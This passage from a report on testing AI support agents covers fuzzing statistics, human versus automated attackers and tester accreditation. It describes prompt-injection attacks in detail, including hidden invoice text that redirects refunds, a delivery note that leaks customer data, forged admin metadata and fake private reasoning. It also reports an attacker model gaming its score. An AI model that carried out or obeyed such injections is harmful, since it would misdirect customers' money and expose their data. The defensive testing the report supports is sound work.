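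About half of the alarms came from prompts that had lost their harmful meaning. But in a wider sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% had kept the original intent, compared with 28% of the prompts that raised an alarm. A search for prompts that a model will answer tends to pick out those that have lost their harmful meaning, because a model is more likely to answer a harmless question. Testers therefore can't check a random sample of a fuzzer's inputs and assume that the prompts that raise alarms are equally sound.

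Rerunning the prompts wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a false alarm can reproduce reliably. When the researchers ran each of the 312 prompts four more times, the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new replies as compliant. A model that answers a harmless question will usually answer it again, and a classifier that misreads one refusal will probably misread a similar one.

The human labels are open to dispute, because the reviewers' agreement on these cases was only 0.557 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The study also doesn't show how many failures the classifiers missed, because nobody reviewed the more than 3,000 replies that raised no alarm. If 1% of those were real failures, there would be more than 30 of them, compared with the 19 that the reviewers confirmed.

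### Why 6.1% doesn't apply to every test

The classifiers had to interpret language, and the reviewers had to judge whether each altered prompt kept its meaning. A program that checks payment records has to do neither, so a retailer that used one to see where refunds went should expect a very different figure. If a seller's text sends a refund to the seller's account, the attack has worked, even if the text no longer resembles the one the fuzzer started from. AgentFuzz, whose oracle was similarly clear-cut, raised no false alarms.

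The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If 20 of 2,000 replies are failures, it raises 20 real alarms and 99 false ones, so 17% of its alarms are real. If 1,000 are failures, it raises 1,000 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 95% are real. Moshood and colleagues tested models that refused nearly everything, which would have lowered their figure even with a fairly good classifier.

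False alarms still cost money because people have to review them. If a reviewer needed five minutes per candidate, the 312 candidates would take 26 hours, or about 82 minutes per confirmed finding. With three reviewers on every case, as in the study, the work would take 78 hours of reviewer time, or about four hours per finding. Reviewers can save time by comparing the two prompts first, which is easier, and judging replies only in the cases that remain. If comparing the prompts takes one minute and judging a reply takes four, a single reviewer would need about 14 hours to compare all 312 pairs and judge the 135 remaining replies.

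The tester can confirm the redirected refund quickly. She resets the order, uploads the same invoice in a fresh session through the page customers use, and checks the payment record. She then uploads the invoice without the hidden text. If the money still goes to the testers' account, something other than the hidden text is responsible, such as a setting left over from an earlier run.

### How many repetitions are enough?

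If the rerun fails, the tester shouldn't discard the candidate, because the payment record shows the money moved once. Like the doctored receipt earlier, an attack that works 2% of the time will often fail in a short test, but it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The tester should leave the run in which the fuzzer found the attack out of the reported success rate. The fuzzer saved that variant because it succeeded, so including the run would inflate the rate.

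Suppose instead that an attack never works in 300 trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the testers can report a 95% upper bound of about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. When no trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this bound.

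A bound of 1% may not be low enough. At that rate, a seller with 1,000 doctored invoices would get about ten refunds. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 trials without a success, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. The trials also have to be independent. If the software stores its answer to the first request and returns it for the other 299, the testers have run only one trial.

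Testers must also decide how to divide their runs among different attacks. Broadwater and Broadwater sent 5,694 prompts to a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 times each in one test and 150 times each in another. The share of unsafe replies hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate how often the model failed, but not to find all the prompts that could make it fail. Some of the additional prompts may be false alarms, since the judge had to flag only one of a prompt's 150 replies for it to be counted.

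Their remedy is to spend the extra runs where failures are likely. Among prompts that had not failed in the first five runs, they trained a model to pick the 10% most likely to fail, and these included 25% of the prompts that later failed. Choosing prompts similar to known failures did nearly as well. A tester with a few hundred runs left could therefore start with the attacks most similar to those that have already worked.

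None of these calculations covers attacks outside the test set. If one doctored invoice fails 300 times, the 1% bound applies only to that invoice on that version of the system, and another wording might work a third of the time. Testing 300 different invoices gives a bound for invoices drawn at random from the same pool, but an attacker won't choose at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict from small tests how often rare failures will occur when a model has many more users, but this method too relies on future queries resembling those in the test.

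### Estimating what the test hasn't found

Testers can still estimate how likely they are to see something new if they continue in the same way. Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, borrowed a method for this from ecology in *STADS* (2018). An ecologist who has seen many species only once should expect to find more, while one who has seen every species dozens of times has probably found most of them. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number:

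chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs run

For example, the testers might run 200 varied invoices through the support agent and record the sequence of tool calls each time. Four sequences account for 120, 50, 20 and 6 of the runs, and four others occur once each. The estimated chance that the next invoice will produce a new sequence is the number of sequences seen once divided by the number of runs, 4 ÷ 200, or about 2%. If only two sequences have occurred exactly once after 2,000 runs, the estimate falls to 0.1%.

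Most new behaviour is harmless, so testers should be less likely to find a new flaw than new behaviour, but only if flaws look different from normal behaviour in their records. In the fuzzer example, the stolen refund had the same sequence of tool calls as two failed attempts. A tester who recorded only the names of the tools would have counted the theft as familiar behaviour. She should also record the destination of each refund.

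The estimate can also be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider a program in which the hundredth input reaches a rarely used part of the code. The number of pieces of code that only one input has reached jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 1,021 ÷ 100, or 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives three inputs out of 100, or 3%. On real programs, this method reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

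Adaptive search causes the opposite and more dangerous error, which is to underestimate the risk. The formula assumes that every input comes from the same source, but a greybox fuzzer keeps changing its pool of seeds. Once the fuzzer had kept the variant claiming that the customer's card had closed, a successful theft became much more likely. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk she thought she had already reached. The paper also proposes estimators that allow for this bias.

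Testers can also mislead themselves by checking the estimate every day and stopping when it looks good, because it will sometimes be low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid whenever the testers stop. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the testers want to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In the simplest version, they start with £1 of imaginary money, multiply it by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure, and multiply it by 0.1 after each session with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, they can't expect to make a profit, and the probability that they ever reach £20 is at most 5%, so they can stop as soon as they have £20.

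With no new failures, this takes 32 sessions. A tester who fixed the number in advance would need 29, so being able to check after every session adds only three. A single new failure takes about 25 clean sessions to make up for. Li and colleagues use a more elaborate version that combines bets of different sizes and starting points, so early failures set the test back less.

A test of the method used records of coding agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, assuming that every label was correct. When a model did most of the labelling and people checked a random share, people had to label 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 sessions in total because the calculation has to allow for the model's mistakes.

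These sessions came from ordinary use of coding agents, and the bound holds only if the test tasks represent future use or differ from it in a known way. Ordinary use doesn't represent a criminal who studies the system for three months. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and fuzzers are no better than the tester's, and says that a security certificate should state the conditions under which its guarantee holds. A tester could honestly report an estimated 2% chance that another invoice from this fuzzer will produce a new sequence of tool calls, but not a 2% chance that the system has an undiscovered flaw.

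### Rating the severity of a confirmed failure

After confirming a failure, the testers have to tell the retailer how serious it is. The rating depends on how often the attack succeeds and who could attempt it, as well as on the reach and reversibility of the harm, described earlier.

OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attack, so the likelihood of an attack is high if an attacker can type directly into the system. For an indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether the attacker can find a place to plant text and change it unnoticed. Testers can lower the rating if the attack triggers an alert and staff would respond in time to limit the harm.

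Four invented findings on the support agent show how these factors combine:

| Finding | Success rate | Who could try it | Reach | Can the retailer undo it? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent insults a customer who provokes it | 40% | Any customer | One conversation | Mostly, with an apology | Low |
| The agent requests a £5,000 refund, and the refund service rejects it | 60% | Any customer | None | Nothing to undo | Low |
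| A doctored invoice redirects a refund | 5% | Any marketplace seller | One refund at a time | Partly, if the bank acts quickly | High |
| A planted delivery note makes the agent send a stranger the whole customer list | 0.1% | Anyone who can write a delivery note | Every customer | No | Critical |

The retailer should remove the agent's access to the full customer list before it works on the insults, even though the attack on the customer list has the lowest success rate. An attacker who planted the note on 1,000 orders would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once, and one success would be enough. The retailer could refund a customer whose £40 went to the wrong account, but it couldn't retrieve thousands of home addresses once someone had copied them. OWASP warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes solely because testers seldom observed them.

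## What do people and automated attackers each find, and how should they be paired?

The retailer has paid for two testers for two weeks, and a fuzzer can run every night. The testers have to decide which work to give it. Three studies compare people with automated attackers on systems that contain a language model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests published defences with both kinds of attacker. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of a website that hosts hacking puzzles. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's automated attacker with attacks from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

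The conditions differed so much that a success rate from one study means little beside a rate from another.

| Comparison | Target | What attackers could see | Effort | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search against contestants | 29 AgentDojo scenarios with various models and defences | The agent's replies and tool calls | Up to 800 queries per scenario for the search, varying amounts for people | The agent carried out the attacker's task |
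| Users of a puzzle site, with and without automation | 30 puzzles, typically a model guarding a secret | The model's replies | As much as each user chose | The user eventually solved the puzzle |
| GPT-Red against contestants | GPT-5.1 in the contest's scenarios | The agent's responses, often with extra detail for GPT-Red | Three weeks for the contest, a limited number of queries for GPT-Red | By the contest's rules, a harmful action that the agent usually also had to hide from the user |

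### Adaptive attacks on 12 defences

An adaptive attack is designed or revised in response to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, so their main results show whether a defence can be broken, but not which kind of attacker is best.

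The researchers used three automated methods. The first used the model's internal parameters to calculate which words to change. They tried it on only one defence and consider such methods unreliable for language models. The second used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring actions more likely. An attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts at each task, received the target's response and a score after each attempt, and was updated along the way. The third was a search much like the fuzzing loop. One language model rewrote promising earlier attacks, and another rated the results from 1 to 10.

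The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ, one of the two projects that Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite as attempts to separate instructions from data. The search attacked agents in AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel tasks that Zhang and colleagues also used. The results for two of the models show how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
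|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A tester who only replayed the stock attack would have given GPT-5 Mini a perfect score even without a defence. PIGuard was the defence that held up best, but with it Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%, so a retailer might not want to use it.

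The search also succeeded more often when the attacking model had a description of the defence. On a third model, it beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description and in 95% with a full one. This is another reason to give the design documents to the retailer's testers and their tools.

The researchers collected human attacks through an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for the agent to find in a tool's output, then watched its reasoning and tool calls, and they beat every challenge. The highest scorer won $8,000, and whoever found the shortest working attack on a challenge won $200.

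The contest and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. But up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search had only one run at each. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have raised its score.

The comparison with individuals is more useful to someone hiring two testers. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants. Even this comparison is rough, because the contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

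People's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded when the agent had no defence and 23.8% when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. PromptGuard only blocks suspicious text, so it is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The difference probably comes from who entered each challenge and how they played. For example, a contestant who already had a working attack could keep submitting shorter versions to win the $200.

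### Puzzle solvers who chose to automate

Dreadnode, an AI security company, runs a website called Crucible where anyone can practise attacking models. In a typical puzzle, the user tries to extract a secret that the model has been told not to reveal. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Users eventually solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of the work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

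This is weaker evidence for automation than it looks, because users chose for themselves whether to automate. Those who wrote attack programs were probably more skilled and more determined than those who typed a few messages and left. Automation was also more common on the hard puzzles because, as Mulla and colleagues point out, nobody bothers to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes.

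The difference in effort is an even bigger problem. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, a session of 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but much of the advantage that Mulla and colleagues measured could come from making more attempts rather than better ones.

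The researchers also had to guess which users had automated their attacks. They counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to sort many of the rest. They therefore counted a user who gave up after three messages as a manual failure.

Automated attackers can still succeed through persistence. In one session, a program tried to get a model to reveal the contents of a hidden database table. It failed 613 times, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the table's name. Few people would have kept going that long. In another session, a person got a secret in 12 attempts by asking for the answer to a riddle about it. When people did solve a puzzle by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions.

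### GPT-Red and the 2025 injection contest

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. In each round, the training program picks an ordinary task for the defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it before submitting a final version. GPT-Red is rewarded if that version achieves a harmful goal within the rules, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its task. As each side improves, the other has to find new methods. Wallace and colleagues used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for this stage of training a major model.

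GPT-Red has better access to the defender than most criminals would, though it has no access to the defender's parameters. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, often including the probability the model assigned to each token. A marketplace seller attacking the support agent would see neither the record nor the probabilities.

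The human attacks came from a three-week contest in 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. They had generous access. They could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and could read the response to an attack before submitting it for judging.

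To compare people with automated attackers, Wallace and colleagues replaced the human attacks in the contest's scenarios with new ones that automated attackers wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without this training, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender. It did better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did best. According to OpenAI figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

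The 13% probably understates the chance that a group of determined people would get in. Across all 13 models, the contestants succeeded in 3.2% of their attempts but 12.8% of the attacks they submitted for judging, so the human success rate depends heavily on what is counted. Treating the contestants as one group, as Nasr and colleagues did, would raise it further. When Dziemian and colleagues later sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, they got about seven per pairing on average, which suggests that most pairings were broken at least once. GPT-5.1 may have been harder to break than the average model, but GPT-Red's lead over the contestants as a group would probably still be much smaller than 84% to 13%.

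OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted all the old human attacks, though the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against the model alone, without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products. This doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at attacking GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks, while the human attacks were a fixed set written months earlier for other models.

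GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues caution that their results don't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. They add that it has had less training on long conversations and attacks hidden in images. These are serious gaps for a support agent that chats with customers and reads their receipts.

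OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender, ran the tests and published the results. It also keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The results may still be right, but an independent test would be much more convincing.

In one trial outside the benchmarks, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent set prices, ordered stock and took messages from customers. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. For the price cut, it posed as an administrator using forged metadata. These attacks are very close to an attack on the retailer's refunds, although people chose the three goals and built the simulation.

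### The case for mainly automated testing

If GPT-Red can do this to a vending machine, the retailer might reasonably ask why it should pay people to write attacks at all. Automated attackers can keep testing without fatigue and repeat the whole search whenever the retailer changes its model or prompts. Paying two people for another fortnight after every update would cost far more.

Automation is also improving at conventional penetration testing. Gray Swan, which ran the 2025 injection contest, reports that in a study it conducted with Stanford, purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals in real-world tests, for much less money. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in AI security, but the claim fits other evidence that machines do well when they can try many things quickly.

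However, in all three comparisons, a person had already chosen the harmful action, written a check for success, and usually picked where the attacker's text would go. Those steps are a large part of the work of testing the support agent. GPT-Red's results don't show that it would have noticed, as a tester did, that the agent had an unnecessary permission to redirect refunds.

Automated tools can sometimes choose their own targets, as AgentFuzz does by searching source code for dangerous operations. But changing a refund's destination isn't dangerous in itself, since human staff do it every day. A tool would need information about the retailer's business to flag this as something the agent shouldn't do.

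An automated attacker can also improve its score without finding a real weakness. When Nasr and colleagues tested the StruQ defence, the attacker's goal was to make the model output a particular phrase. It learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This showed nothing about the defence, so the researchers had to check the attacks by hand.

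### The case for letting experts lead

People can bring knowledge that nobody thought to include in the test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that outside testers got past the safeguards against sexual images in OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, by using "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system. An automated attacker that only varied known forbidden requests could have missed the idea. Scientists have also helped OpenAI assess how well its models design biological experiments, which requires specialist knowledge. For the retailer, the most useful expert might be its own fraud analyst.

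The contests support expert-led testing less than they seem to. The retailer is hiring two people, not 500, and can't assume that either is as good as the best contestant. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Two average testers working by hand could easily find less than an automated search would.

Automated attackers can also find new kinds of attack. During training, GPT-Red learned to write text that looked like the defender's own private reasoning, which the defender then acted on as its own. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, though other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. Nasr and colleagues, however, noticed no completely new strategy in the attacks their search produced.

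*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement and help testers develop their skills, which is a longer-term reason to keep people involved. If a firm gives all its routine attacks to a fuzzer, its junior testers may never get the practice they need to recognise an unusual one. That would hurt the firm more than the retailer, which only needs a good test this month.

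Experts should probably lead the first test of the support agent, because nobody yet knows which failures would matter or how they might combine, but most of the attempts should still be automated. When the retailer changes its model three months later, the goals and checks will already exist, so a mainly automated test makes more sense, with a person to review the results and look for anything new in the design.

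### Where people can intervene in a fuzzer's work

A tester doesn't have to choose between leaving a fuzzer alone and doing its job by hand. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 44 papers on involving people in fuzzing. They divide the work into five phases and distinguish monitoring, in which a person only watches, from steering, in which a person changes what the fuzzer does. The papers concern ordinary software, but each phase has an equivalent on the support agent:

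| Phase | An example from ordinary software | What a tester could do on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the target | Mark a hidden value in the source code so that the fuzzer takes account of it | Make the fuzzer record each refund's destination as well as the tool's name |
| Managing seeds | Write an input by hand to get past a check that has stopped the fuzzer | Write an invoice that claims the customer's card has closed |
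| Scheduling | Pause the fuzzer and reorder its queue | Move variants that made the agent hand over to staff to the back of the queue |
| Creating test cases | Protect parts of the input from mutation | Keep the order number and price fixed so that the invoice stays valid |
| Running tests | Watch charts of crashes and coverage | Watch payments and network logs for anything that should stop the test |

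The changes to preparation and scheduling would both have improved the earlier five-iteration search, which recorded only tool names and kept a variant that a thief would not want.

People mostly steer in the early phases and monitor while the tests run. Of the 25 studies in Yu and colleagues' summary, 14 let people steer the choice or management of seeds. People could monitor the running tests in 23 but couldn't steer that phase in any of them. Some tools do let people change the queue partway through a run. This pattern shows where researchers have built tools, which may not be where people's help is most valuable.

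Another system in the review tests drones in layers. Experts use the results of one layer to choose which tests to take to the next, up to real-world flights. The retailer's testers similarly choose which attacks on the test copy to repeat in production.

Yu and colleagues' review leaves out papers in which people only examine the final results, and it doesn't cover how to decide whether a result is a failure. It therefore offers little guidance on confirming findings, a step in which false alarms can take up much of a tester's time.

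### A pairing procedure for the support agent

OpenAI describes a division of labour in which people help to identify diverse issues and attacks, and automated methods help to brainstorm and generate more examples. On the support agent, the testers could do this in six steps:

1. Choose the goals. Each one needs a check for success, preferably one that a program can run.
2. Write the seeds. Each should contain a different idea, because the fuzzer can produce the rewordings. Ten seeds that all claim a manager's authority are worth little more than one.
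3. Let the fuzzer vary the seeds on a test copy, within the agreed limits on requests and money. The testers look at its progress at least once a day, drop seeds that lead nowhere and add new ones.
4. Confirm the candidates. A tester reruns each one with and without the malicious text and measures its success rate.
5. Link the findings. A tester combines the confirmed weaknesses into complete attacks and demonstrates them.
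6. Return the confirmed cases to the fuzzer as seeds, and save them as tests to repeat after every update.

The last step can lead to new attacks as well as further versions of the same one. Suppose the fuzzer finds an invoice that redirects a £40 refund by claiming that the customer's card has closed. A tester confirms it, then tries the same text in a delivery note, which many more people can write, and gives that to the fuzzer as a new seed. Overnight, the fuzzer finds a wording that works there. The tester remembers the fraud analyst's warning that nobody closely checks claims under £50, so she tests whether the refund service limits repeated refunds. It doesn't, so an attacker could repeat the £40 theft across hundreds of orders. The fuzzer found both working texts, but it was the tester who thought of trying the delivery note and connected the attack to the missing limit.

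If the testers feed back only successful attacks, the fuzzer may spend the rest of the test on one trick, much as the automated attacker in the AutoPI comparison relied almost entirely on claims of authority. To reduce this risk, the testers could reserve perhaps a third of the fuzzer's runs for seeds that have nothing in common with the confirmed cases. That share is a judgement, and the best figure will depend on the system.

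If the retailer is choosing between two models, the testers should first search for attacks on the one that seems more robust, then try the successful ones on the other. NIST reports that in the 2025 contest, attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

### An illustrative ten-day plan

The following plan is illustrative and doesn't come from any study. It divides two testers' time over ten working days, or 20 tester-days.

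| Days | The testers | The fuzzer | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study the design, choose goals and check the limits on the tools | Off | 2 |
| 2 | Try honest requests and write the automatic checks | Runs overnight with stock attacks only | 2 |
| 3–4 | Attack by hand, especially in long conversations, and write seeds | Tests the PDF parser by day and varies the new seeds overnight | 4 |
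| 5 | Review candidates, drop weak seeds and add new ones | Runs all weekend with the revised seeds | 2 |
| 6–7 | Confirm findings and link them into complete attacks | Varies confirmed cases overnight, with some unrelated seeds | 4 |
| 8 | Review the last candidates and attack anything the fuzzer couldn't reach | Repeats confirmed attacks to measure their success rates | 2 |
| 9 | Retest any repairs and remove planted text | Tries new wordings against the repairs | 2 |
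| 10 | Write the report, including what nobody tested | Off | 2 |

If each run of the agent takes a minute, the fuzzer can make 840 runs in a 14-hour night. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so one night is enough to try about four goals with 200 runs each. Once a search stops improving, a new seed is likely to be more useful than more runs with the old one.

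Reviewing candidates could take more time than the plan allows, especially if a model judges the replies. The testers should set a daily limit and start with the candidates that would do the most damage if they were real.

Under the plan, testers attack by hand before they review most of the fuzzer's results, because a tester who starts by reading a hundred successful authority claims may find it hard to think of other kinds of attack. Testers also handle most of the long conversations, since there are too many possible ones for a fuzzer to cover in a few nights.

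### Has anyone measured the combination?

No published study appears to have compared people alone, automated attackers alone and a combination of the two on the same AI-enabled system with the same budget. The closest figures come from Dreadnode's website, where users' attempts to solve a puzzle were manual, fully automated or a mix of the two. Users succeeded in 47.6% of the manual attempts, 76.9% of the 160 fully automated ones and 63.1% of the 187 that mixed manual and automated sessions.

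We can't tell from these figures whether combining manual and automated work helped users. The mixed group was less successful than the group that used automation alone, but it would also tend to contain the hardest cases, because users had reason to switch methods only when they were stuck. Mulla and colleagues still recommend that people develop the strategy and programs explore it, which is sensible advice that their data don't test.

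In the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used for their comparison, the best individual succeeded in about 22 and the automated search in 20. These totals also don't show how much using both would add, because that depends on how far their successes overlapped. If the search succeeded only where the person did, it would have added nothing. If it succeeded in all the scenarios where the person failed, together they would have covered all 29.

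A testing firm can collect some evidence of its own on whether its testers' seeds are worth the two days they take to write. In the ten-day plan, the fuzzer runs on the second night with stock attacks, before it has any of the testers' seeds. The firm can record what the fuzzer finds that night, what the testers find by hand, and what appears only after the fuzzer starts to vary their seeds. One engagement would prove very little, because the later runs also have more time. The same pattern over twenty engagements would be much better evidence, if the firm gave the stock attacks as many runs as the testers' seeds.

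## What does accreditation of a testing firm vouch for?

A retailer choosing a firm to test its support agent is more likely to find a badge on the firm's website than a record of how well the firm's methods worked over twenty engagements. The badge usually stands for accreditation, a third party's finding that the firm meets a published standard. CREST, a non-profit body established in 2006, accredits cybersecurity firms around the world. In July and August 2026 it opened two AI schemes, one for firms that use AI in their testing and one for firms that test AI-enabled systems. A firm can hold the first accreditation without having tested a system like the retailer's.

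### Four things that buyers confuse

A supplier may call itself "accredited" or "certified" on the strength of four quite different checks.

| What someone checked | Example | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A testing firm | CREST accredits a firm for penetration testing | The firm's procedures and staffing met CREST's standard |
| A person | A tester passes an exam or earns a professional title | This tester has shown certain knowledge or skills |
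| The client's own management | An auditor certifies the retailer to ISO/IEC 42001 | The retailer has an organised way of handling AI risks |
| A particular system | Testers attack the current version of the support agent | Certain attacks did or didn't work on that version |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the bodies that issue certificates for the standard, and those bodies check their clients. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first body UKAS accredited for this standard, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). Neither check requires anyone to attack the support agent, so the retailer could earn the certificate while the agent still had permission to redirect refunds.

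A test result is much more specific. FIOR, a British company, sells a gateway that blocks unauthorised actions by AI agents. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* repeats FIOR's statement that the testing firm NCC Group evaluated 72 security claims about the product. NCC Group's published report identifies no unmet claims and one area of doubt. The result is useful to a buyer of version 26.2 of the gateway, but a later version could behave differently.

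Some test results have little to do with attackers. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes BSI's new assessment of language-model applications, which measures qualities such as correctness, relevance and toxicity. The support agent could score well on all of these and still pay a seller who hides text in an invoice.

"Accredited" has a second meaning for firms. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists the accountancy firm KPMG as a laboratory for testing the security of IT products under the standard ISO/IEC 17025. UKAS awards this accreditation, which is separate from CREST's.

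### CREST's survey of 62 providers

CREST developed its AI schemes after surveying 62 cybersecurity providers in 19 countries. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 69% used AI in penetration testing and that 76% had increased their use over the past year. They mostly used it for tasks that involve a lot of reading and writing. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* reports that 47% used it to write reports and 44% to scan systems and list what is on them. Only 9% used autonomous agents to carry out tests.

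The survey, which CREST published, drew on CREST-accredited organisations (Simpson, 2026), so it reveals little about firms outside the scheme. Firms with a strong interest in AI may also have been more likely to reply. Even if the 62 had been a random sample, the true share of firms using AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

No whole number of firms out of 62 rounds to 9%, so that figure may be a share of a smaller group. It would fit 4 of the 43 firms that used AI in testing, in which case only about 6% of all the firms surveyed used autonomous agents. The share that had increased their use is larger than the share that used AI in testing at all, so the two questions probably covered different activities or different groups of firms.

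Firms told CREST that the output of AI tools varied in quality, led to false confidence and created extra checking work. One participant at a CREST discussion in Abu Dhabi said, "The AI guard rail is me." Much of the July scheme turns that attitude into written rules.

### The July scheme: how a firm uses AI

Suppose one of the retailer's testers pastes a log from the support agent into a public chatbot for a summary, giving the chatbot's owner the customers' addresses in the log. The scheme CREST opened on 28 July 2026 is meant to prevent such accidents on any penetration test, whether or not the target contains a model.

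Simpson (2026), who announced the scheme for CREST, describes two additions to CREST's standards. Domain 7 is part of the general requirements for every firm CREST accredits. Annex B is part of the penetration-testing standard and applies to firms that use AI in their tests.

*How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, by Kucinic, is the fullest public account of Domain 7 and Annex B. Kucinic writes that Domain 7 is compulsory and Annex B is optional. He is vice-president of operations at Packetlabs, one of the first firms to earn the accreditation, so he has an interest in making it sound demanding.

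Under Domain 7, a firm must have documented controls wherever its use of AI could affect matters such as client confidentiality, professional judgement or the final report. These controls must cover any tool that handles source code, passwords, logs or screenshots, even if it only summarises them. The firm must have a policy on AI use, restrict unauthorised tools and make sure its staff understand what AI does badly.

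Annex B has six parts. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Part | What the firm must do | What this could mean for the retailer's test |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI.1, methodology | Define where AI fits in, and keep qualified people responsible for the outcome | A named tester answers for what the fuzzer did and didn't try |
| PT-AI.2, scope | Keep AI-assisted work within the agreed limits | An automated attacker can't follow a link to the courier's systems |
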